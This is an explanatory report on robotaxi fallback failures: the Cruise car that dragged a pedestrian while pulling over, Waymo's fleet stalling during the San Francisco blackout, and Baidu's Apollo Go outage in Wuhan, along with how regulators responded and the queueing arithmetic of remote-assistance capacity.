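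To measure delays, the city would have to match the time and location of each stop with its dispatch and transit records. Matching would also show how many of the 1,593 stops blocked anyone, which Waymo says the total cannot show. The city cannot do this now because it lacks the details of the stoppage reports, which Waymo claims are confidential. SFMTA has asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject such claims and to require companies to share the number, duration and location of stops with local authorities that ask for them.

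Regulators have not yet made approval depend on such evidence. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions, and they approved its expansion in August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review, because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on public roads.

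## Case reports: single vehicles that stopped or pulled over badly

To learn why a particular fallback went wrong, investigators have to reconstruct the event from the vehicle's records, because counts of stops and crashes don't explain individual failures. One of the most detailed public reconstructions covers a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

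The main evidence is two documents that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2024: a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise dealt with regulators, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, supplied the data Exponent used, and redacted much of the technical analysis before releasing it. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school center, noted that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two documents. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

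The times and speeds come mostly from the car's logs and cameras, so they are more reliable than the opinions about what anyone could have avoided. However, the other car's brake lights come on 1.7 seconds earlier in Exponent's summary than in its detailed account.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan to its left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian walked against the signal into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

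| Time | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 22 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking first | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 31 km/h |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her, and 0.23 s later its left front wheel runs over her | 30 km/h |
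| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her | Up to 12 km/h |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her trapped body resists the car's motion | |
| 5.8 s | The mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop | |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest with a tire on her leg | 0 |

Whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, just as she landed in its lane, would have prevented the collision. A human needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so Exponent reasonably concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It also writes that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. This seems to conflict with its own calculation, which puts the last chance to brake two seconds after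 the Nissan's impact.

According to Koopman, before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the car more than doubled its speed while she was walking through its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else that person's safety requires. Koopman also says the car tracked her until the Nissan hit her and then lost track of her, although a person who has just been hit a few feet away is probably still nearby.

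### Why the car moved again

Cruise had designed its cars to choose between two responses to a collision, staying where they were or pulling over out of traffic. Exponent's account of the choice can be put in four steps:

1. The car's collision detection system registers an impact.
2. It sorts whatever the car has hit into two groups, large objects such as motor vehicles, and people or other small objects. Anything it cannot identify goes into the second group.
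3. It works out which side of the car was hit, using the tracking data from just before the impact.
4. It estimates how severe the collision was and picks a response.

The first two steps worked. By then the software could not reliably identify the pedestrian, but this made no difference because it treated an unidentified object just like a person.

The third step failed because the pedestrian was lying so low and close to the front of the car that the car's body blocked the lidars' view of her. They could detect only a raised leg, bent outward toward the next lane, so the tracking data placed her beside the car and the system recorded a side impact. In the fourth step, the system rated the collision as less severe than a frontal one and ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

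The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane between it and the curb, and could have met the requirement by staying there. But the digital map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the ADS rejected the position and drove on to find another. The car would have stayed where it was if the ADS had identified the impact location correctly, and probably also if the map had been correct.

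The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then pulled over. Its left side camera captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the pullover. The ADS briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It also did not connect them with the spinning wheel or with the person who had disappeared from its tracking data seconds earlier.

The pullover ended for an unrelated reason, when a monitor meant for broken parts detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The ADS entered a degraded state and stopped the car over the next three seconds. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m), according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise has five such states, much like the ladder of responses in the engineering section, ranging from carrying on until the end of the shift to stopping quickly in the lane. Exponent found no hardware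 failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

### Whether to pull over after a collision

Cruise's rule had some justification. After a scrape between two cars, moving aside protects everyone from a second crash. BSI and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium both prefer a stop outside the traffic lanes. San Francisco officials had also complained for months about robotaxis that stalled in traffic, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

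But there was little to gain on that street, where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h). A driver who arrived at that speed, reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 6 m/s² would have needed about 27 m to stop behind the car. Emergency crews and their vehicles would soon have blocked the lane anyway.

Dragging a person under the car is also far more harmful than staying stopped unnecessarily. Suppose it is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a city lane for a minute. Then moving off at once is better than waiting a minute for advice only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. It is hard to justify an estimate that low when the car has just hit something it classified as a person and its sensors have a blind spot beneath it.

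Koopman therefore recommends that after such a collision a car stay still until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be underneath, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and heard bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this because one of the two staff members declined an interview and the other did not reply. If the notes are right, waiting a few seconds could have prevented the dragging.

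Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists a driver on board as another way the company could have avoided the dragging. Exponent partly supports this view, writing that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. But putting a driver in every car is a very expensive way to address one error, and a short wait would address the same error at little cost.

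The crash also exposes a gap in SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition (MRC), which addresses the risk of another crash but gives no guidance on people already hurt. The car's final position arguably meets the definition, even though one of its tires was resting on a woman's leg.

### What the recall changed

Cruise halted its driverless fleet on October 26 and a week later filed a recall covering all 950 copies of the driverless software that contained the collision detection system. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the system could make a car pull over when it should stay stopped, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. With the new software, the car would have stayed stopped on October 2.

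The recall report does not explain how the new software achieves this, or whether a car would now wait for a human before moving. Nor does it explain what would happen after a real side impact with a person, who could still fall under a rear wheel. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), warns more broadly that any further movement after a crash can worsen injuries or cause another crash.

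Cruise reviewed old driving data, ran simulations and estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash cannot confirm or refute that estimate, because Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles in all when it happened. If such events occur at random, one event in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 0.9 million miles and one in 200 million. Case reports like this one can describe a mechanism in detail, but they cannot show how often it operates. Investigators also pick the cases that ended badly, so pullovers that went well after a collision leave no comparable record.

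### What Cruise left out

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and found skin on the road two or three car lengths behind the car. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer wrote in the company's incident channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed city, state and federal officials that day.

At those briefings, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event and waited for questions. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably spoiled the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24.

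NHTSA's *Consent Order* describes a similar omission in Cruise's written reports. Cruise had to report the crash after one day and again after ten, describing what happened before, during and after it. Both reports left out everything the car did after its first stop. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had received on the first day.

The following year, the California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 (SFist, 2024). In September NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required at least two years of extra reporting on mileage, software updates and traffic violations. In November Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It did so under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims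 Journal, 2024).

Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise accepted all of the firm's conclusions. However, Cruise was later charged with providing the record to impede or influence the investigation, and it admitted submitting a false report to influence it. Cruise's chief executive left after the crash, and nine others, including senior people in legal affairs and safety, left in December 2023.

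The omission matters for research as well as for the law. Anyone relying on Cruise's first two reports would have concluded that the car braked hard after someone else's crash and stopped, as a fallback should. The studies by Jang and by Teoh and colleagues are based on reports filed under the same federal order. Such studies can detect a harmful fallback only if companies describe what their cars did after the first stop. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four more of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

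### Cars that stayed when they should have moved

A car that stays put can obstruct a rescue, although doing so would have spared the pedestrian in San Francisco. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six emergencies through March 2026 in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo car. In one, the officer was on the way to a mass shooting. In June, another officer moved a Waymo that was blocking the road to a natural gas explosion at an apartment building.

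TNW does not give the cause of either stop or the length of the delay, so we can learn much less about the mechanism from these cases than from the Cruise crash. But a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance even on a street wide enough for both. If a robotaxi 2 m wide stops in the middle of a street with 6 m between its parked cars, it leaves 2 m on each side, too little for an ambulance 2.4 m wide. The ambulance could pass if the robotaxi moved one meter to the side, but to do that the robotaxi would have to roll forward several meters, about as far as the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian.

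The same small movement can therefore be the best or the worst thing a stopped car could do, depending on whether anyone is under or beside the car, whether an emergency vehicle needs the space, and whether there is another way through. The car may be unable to perceive some of this. It might detect a siren but not recognize that the ambulance is stuck behind it, and it might not distinguish a firefighter waving it forward from any other pedestrian in the road.

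People at the scene usually know whether a stopped car should stay or move. Eight minutes after the Cruise crash, emergency responders used the car's communication link to ask the staff in Arizona to keep it where it was while they freed the pedestrian. In the Waymo cases, officers wanted the cars moved and had to do it themselves. A fast, reliable way for responders to instruct a car, or the people assisting it, would help in both situations.

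It would also make Koopman's advice safer to follow. Waiting for a human does little harm if the answer comes within ten seconds, but someone could die if an ambulance is waiting behind the car and nobody answers for ten minutes. A rule that keeps a car still after a collision therefore needs a limit on how long the car may wait for an answer, and a person who can reach the car if that limit passes.

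### NHTSA's letter to developers

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this inability a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use the term for a shortcoming in a system whose parts all work as designed, and Koopman had applied it to the Cruise crash. This matters for the fallback because a monitor that looks for faults will find none. The car may drive into an emergency scene it doesn't recognize, or it may block the road if it detects something unusual and stops as a precaution.

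Morrison also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Cruise's chief executive had used the same phrase about the 2023 crash, and staff had called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". That sequence was indeed very unusual, but a fleet that drives in cities every day will regularly meet fire engines and ambulances, so a developer has to design for them.

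The letter does not give the number of incidents, their dates or the companies involved, so readers cannot tell from it whether cars interfere more often per mile than before or whether there are more of them on the road. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* identified Waymo, which then ran driverless cars in 11 US cities, as the obvious target. Waymo declined to comment.

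NHTSA asked developers to present their solutions at meetings before the end of July. It threatened to use its enforcement powers against companies that leave significant safety problems unsolved, but named no penalty. A week after the letter, it had not opened the kind of formal investigation that often follows similar concerns, according to Axios. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major guidance for developers since 2017. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that Texas had already tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders.

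Axios expects companies either to improve how the cars handle emergencies on their own or to employ more remote staff who can quickly get the cars out of the way. More staff would shorten the wait for an answer, but they would not have helped the pedestrian in San Francisco unless the car had also been programmed to wait for their answer.

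## Case reports: whole fleets stopping at once

A car that waits for a remote assistant needs someone free to answer. On December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco sent requests for help faster than its staff could respond. On March 31, 2026, many robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan in one evening. Both events did their damage because many cars stopped together, unlike the Cruise crash, which came from one car's mistakes.

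### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

The timeline below comes from Waymo's filing to the state regulator and from text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and its story also ran in Mass Transit as *CA* (2026).

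| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross dark intersections without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins calling cars back because its own facilities have power cuts |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire |
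| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up parking and recalling its cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana writes that all the reported locations are clear |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's managers said the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They also said Waymo did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to take riders to their destinations. The protocol is a good reason to finish a trip, but it doesn't explain why the company kept offering new ones until almost six.

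By Waymo's count, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more described earlier. Some of those stops had causes other than dark signals, so there was less than one long stop at a dark signal for every 4.4 successful crossings.

A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 of the manual retrievals mentioned earlier (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes 63 cars stopped in intersections, but that figure is probably the number of manual retrievals. Waymo says some of the retrieved cars had parked out of traffic, so the figure is a poor measure of how many intersections they blocked.

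Some cars blocked one another. Six Waymos closed an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. In a line of cars, staff have to free the one at the front first. If they answer seven cars in random order, they reach the front car fourth on average, and the cars they answered earlier still can't move. If those cars then have to send another request, the queue of requests gets longer. Smith noticed the same problem in pictures from that day and suspects it is hard to solve for a company that treats each car as independent.

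Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself, which is plausible. Police had to direct traffic at some intersections, and the city advised residents to stay home. The stop counts do not distinguish congestion that the cars caused from congestion that trapped them.

### How half a fleet comes to a halt

A hypothetical example shows how a fleet can cope for hours and then fail within minutes. A fleet of 800 cars has 40 remote staff, who each take one minute to handle a request, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. Each car stays stopped from the time it sends a request until it receives an answer.

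In normal traffic, each moving car sends the staff one request an hour. That makes 13 requests a minute, a third of what the staff can handle, so somebody is nearly always free. Each car stays stationary for one minute per request, so about 13 are stationary at any moment.

Now suppose that dark signals cause each moving car to send a request every ten minutes. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the staff can clear. But cars stop while they wait and send no new requests, so the queue grows only until the cars still moving send 40 requests a minute. At that point, 400 cars are moving and 400 are stopped in the queue. Since the staff clear 40 requests a minute, each car waits 400/40 = 10 minutes.

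More generally, suppose a staff clears C requests a minute and each of N cars drives for T minutes between requests. Once the cars have overloaded the staff, N − CT of them are stopped at any moment, and each stop lasts N/C − T minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 26 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | About 45 | Just over 1 minute |
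| 15 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

The number of stopped cars more than quadruples between the third row and the fourth. A company that watches only its waiting times would get almost no warning, because those times barely change until the staff are at full capacity.

The queue also builds quickly. If each car's requests jump from one an hour to one every ten minutes, about 260 cars are standing still after ten minutes. Once requests fall back to normal, the queue takes about 12 minutes to clear, provided the cars can move when they get their answers. In San Francisco, some could not because another Waymo was blocking them.

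Waymo keeps the frequency of its requests confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely the example matches what happened. The example does fit the company's account, in which several hours of ordinary operation were followed by a sudden backlog.

### Other explanations for the stops

Smith suggested three causes before Waymo had published its explanation, and he labeled all three as speculation.

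He wondered whether the power cut had also taken down the wireless networks, so that the cars couldn't reach anyone. CBS News later reported as fact that the 5G network had failed and the cars had lost contact. Waymo's account contradicts this, because its staff had a backlog of requests, which means requests were reaching them. Individual cars may still have lost their connection in some places.

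The assistants may also have answered, but the ADS found none of their suggestions acceptable. Waymo's account neither confirms this nor rules it out. The ADS may have had trouble finding a gap at a crowded, dark intersection.

Last, Smith suggested that Waymo sorted and assigned its requests badly, which could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo has since created what SFCTA calls a triage-type system for prioritizing operational problems. This change suggests there was room for improvement, but it doesn't show that poor sorting caused the December delays.

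Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News. That fairly describes the backlog, but the ADS design also determined where the cars waited. A car waiting in the middle of an intersection can block traffic in every direction, rather than the one lane it would block at the stop line.

### What regulators and the city learned

California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission both said they were looking into the outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The commission obtained the number of stops after a judge reprimanded Waymo for calling it a trade secret. Waymo's own account is still the fullest public explanation of the cause. The company told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's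 current rulemaking needed to address. That rulemaking reached a proposed decision, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), in September 2026, more than eight months after the blackout.

The surge that delayed the cars also delayed people who called to report them. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law now requires operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

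Waymo says it has made two technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces how many requests they send. In the example, this corresponds to a longer driving time between requests, which is an effective change. The company also told supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents but did not say by how much.

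These changes mostly address power cuts, but later disruptions had other triggers. After gridlock on the Fourth of July, Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A car that can handle a dark intersection may still stop at deep water, as it probably should, and a fleet of such cars can then block traffic again.

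### The Wuhan outage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads. Police responded with transport officials and Apollo Go staff. Early the next morning, police said that they suspected a system failure and that nobody was hurt, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

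Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that some cars stopped in the main lanes of the Third Ring expressway for more than 30 minutes and that other vehicles rear-ended them. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) also mentions online videos of rear-ended cars.

Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out, according to a traffic officer cited by Reuters. Their caution was reasonable, because many of the people killed around disabled cars are on foot. One rider said she and two friends spent about 90 minutes in their car, according to TechRadar. AI Directory (2026) puts the longest wait at two hours but cites only unnamed reports. Passengers told Internet Info Agency that the app kept showing their trips as normal and that they could not reach customer service for long periods.

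Reported counts range from about 80 to 200 cars. The figure with the clearest origin is "at least 100", which a traffic officer gave in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to Reuters (2026). Internet Info Agency instead gives 100 as a maximum ("up to 100"). In their statement, the police said only that there were numerous cars.

### A lost connection or a stop command

Accounts of the cause conflict. In one, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered their fallback. Apollo Go's customer service told local media that the problem involved network abnormalities, according to EVMagz, and the experts cited by Internet Info Agency also suspected the communication links. But customer service is a weak source here, because City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a representative, when asked, claimed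 to know nothing of a widespread malfunction.

In the other account, engineers sent the cars a command to stop. The police's phrase, "system failure", is compatible with both accounts. The rider in TechRadar's report said her car stopped four or five times before it parked in front of an intersection. That fits an unreliable connection better than a single command, but it is one person's experience, and other faults could produce the same pattern. Accounts of when service resumed also conflict, so the length of the outage is uncertain.

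What needs fixing depends on which of these happened. If the connection failed, the cars had a fallback that worked without one, as the teleoperation preprint in the engineering section recommends, but it stopped them in the wrong places. A car with working sensors and steering can reach the roadside without a server. If engineers sent a command, the cars may have carried it out correctly, and the questions are who can stop a whole fleet and whether the command accounts for where each car is.

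Baidu had advertised a "six-layer" minimal risk condition (MRC) design for its robotaxis, which suggests a graded set of responses like the ladder in the engineering section. If the cars in Wuhan could still sense and steer, such a design should have moved most of them out of the main lanes and stopped cars in their lanes only as a last resort.

### The permit freeze

The Chinese government responded by suspending new licenses for automated vehicles across the mainland, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Miller (2026), in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, dates the suspension to April 29 and says it covered fleet expansions, new pilot programs and city-level services. Miller writes for an investor website, so the date and scope are less certain than the suspension.

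A freeze affects companies whose cars never failed, and it doesn't change the cars already on the road. But the queue example gives one argument for it. If each car requests help every ten minutes, the staff can keep only 400 cars moving, whatever the size of the fleet. A company that expands from 800 to 1,200 cars without adding staff would then have 800 stopped cars instead of 400.

China's mandatory standard, published at the end of July, mostly covers where an individual car should stop. Such a rule would help on an expressway, but a hundred cars can still block traffic across a district even if each one stops where the rule allows.

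### Why a hundred stops are worse than a hundred times one

The engineering section described a common-cause failure inside a car, where one software error disables both copies of a computer. A robotaxi fleet can fail in a similar way because its hundreds of identical cars run the same software and rely on the same servers and staff. If one car can't handle a situation, others in the same place at the same time probably can't either.

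Suppose that each of 800 cars is stalled 1% of the time, independently of the rest. On average eight are stalled, and the chance that more than 25 are stalled at a given moment is less than one in a million. An outage that stops 400 cars for one hour a year raises the yearly average by less than 0.05 of a car, so a regulator who looks only at averages would hardly notice it, even though it blocks the city.

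The crash risk also adds up across the fleet. At the theory section's invented rate of 0.0002 crashes per minute stopped in a lane, a hundred cars that each stand in traffic for 30 minutes would be stopped for 3,000 minutes in total. The expected number of crashes would be 0.6, and the chance of at least one would be 45%.

Delays can grow faster than the number of stopped cars, because drivers also lose their detours. If an ambulance has three routes to a hospital, and each is independently blocked 1% of the time, all three are blocked one time in a million. If stalled cars block each route 30% of the time, all three are blocked one time in 37.

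The event that stops a fleet may itself be an emergency, so the risk of blocking an ambulance is highest when the city needs the most ambulances. During the blackout, calls to 911 rose by 40%, according to GSMinfo. Stalled cars also delayed firefighters on their way to fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

When cars share software, problems in a few can give regulators a reason to stop the whole fleet. On November 17, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the Department of Motor Vehicles had ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. If the cars run the same software, those that have not yet encountered such a zone may have the same weakness.

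### Asking for help less often

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that Waymo's cars could have cleared the jams if the company had let them operate without the extra layer of checking. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection.

The queue example supports his point about the jams. If cars send requests every 20 minutes instead of every 10, the number of stopped cars falls from 400 to about 45. Doubling the staff instead leaves about 75 cars stopped and probably costs far more.

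Without the check, some cars will cross when they should have waited. If all 7,000 crossings went well, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 2,300 such crossings go wrong. But cars ask for help when they are unsure, so the crossings they now ask about are likely to be harder than average. The 7,000 crossings are therefore not enough evidence to justify dropping the check altogether.

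A developer could instead limit the wait. A car at the stop line that has had no answer after a minute might turn right, which avoids crossing the intersection, and look for somewhere to park. It would still need a gap in traffic, and the passenger would end up on the wrong street, but the car would free the lane without human help.

### Spare staff

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University who has advised the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for catastrophic failures. But these staff would be idle most of the time. In the example, 80 people would be on duty, and only 13 of them would have work on an ordinary day.

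Calling in extra staff as needed is cheaper but slow. If they log on half an hour after the surge begins, about 380 cars have already stopped. Waymo's director of product management said at the hearing that the company can increase the number of assistants as demand changes, but it evidently did not add them fast enough in December. An alert like the one Waymo has since installed helps only if trained people can start within minutes, which might be possible if they already work for the company in other jobs.

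Extra assistants also can't help a car without a connection. The company needs crews on the street for those cars, and supervisors discussed whether workers from a delivery company such as DoorDash could help. This would put more people on foot among stopped cars, which is acceptable on a quiet city street but dangerous on an expressway.

### Fewer cars, parked in stages

Waymo ended the disruption by telling its cars to pull over and then bringing them back to its depots in waves. Sending them all at once would have created new jams. At 6.5 m per car, 800 cars parked end to end need 5.2 km of curb. A widely shared video from the evening of the blackout showed waiting Waymos crowding the street outside one of the company's depots.

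A coordinator could assign each car its own parking place and clear the busiest intersections first. This requires a working connection, and the last cars to park must keep driving in conditions that the company has already judged too difficult. Without a connection, each car could wait a random time of up to 20 minutes before looking for a place, so that a fleet of 800 cars would leave the road at about 40 a minute instead of all at once. A delay is suitable only for cars that can still drive safely.

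Engineers could stagger their own commands in the same way, by stopping ten cars and checking where they end up before stopping the rest. But if the cars have a dangerous fault, hundreds of them will keep driving with it until the check is done.

Having fewer cars in the area beforehand also helps. According to GSMinfo, San Francisco now keeps robotaxis out of the area around large events. The city's fire and emergency departments want to send warnings to avoid an area directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing. Closing an area early deprives riders of trips, sometimes for an emergency that turns out to be minor.

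### Rehearsing a disaster

Smith and the law scholar Matt Wansley have called for developers, regulators and local officials to plan together for emergencies, including lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the cars themselves. San Francisco's transportation authority intends to use a federal grant to develop procedures for such emergencies with a neighboring county and the companies.

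Parts of such a plan are cheap to test. A company could send its remote center 80 simulated requests a minute on a quiet afternoon and measure the delays, and a city could call the hotline 31 times. Full exercises with cars and emergency crews cost more, take first responders away from their work, and prepare people only for the scenarios that planners anticipated.

Koopman argues that after a wrong response to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could darken the signals, cut the wireless network and block the roads at almost the same time. The cars would then face the same problem as in San Francisco, and perhaps the one in Wuhan too, and neither more remote staff nor an orderly recall would reach them.
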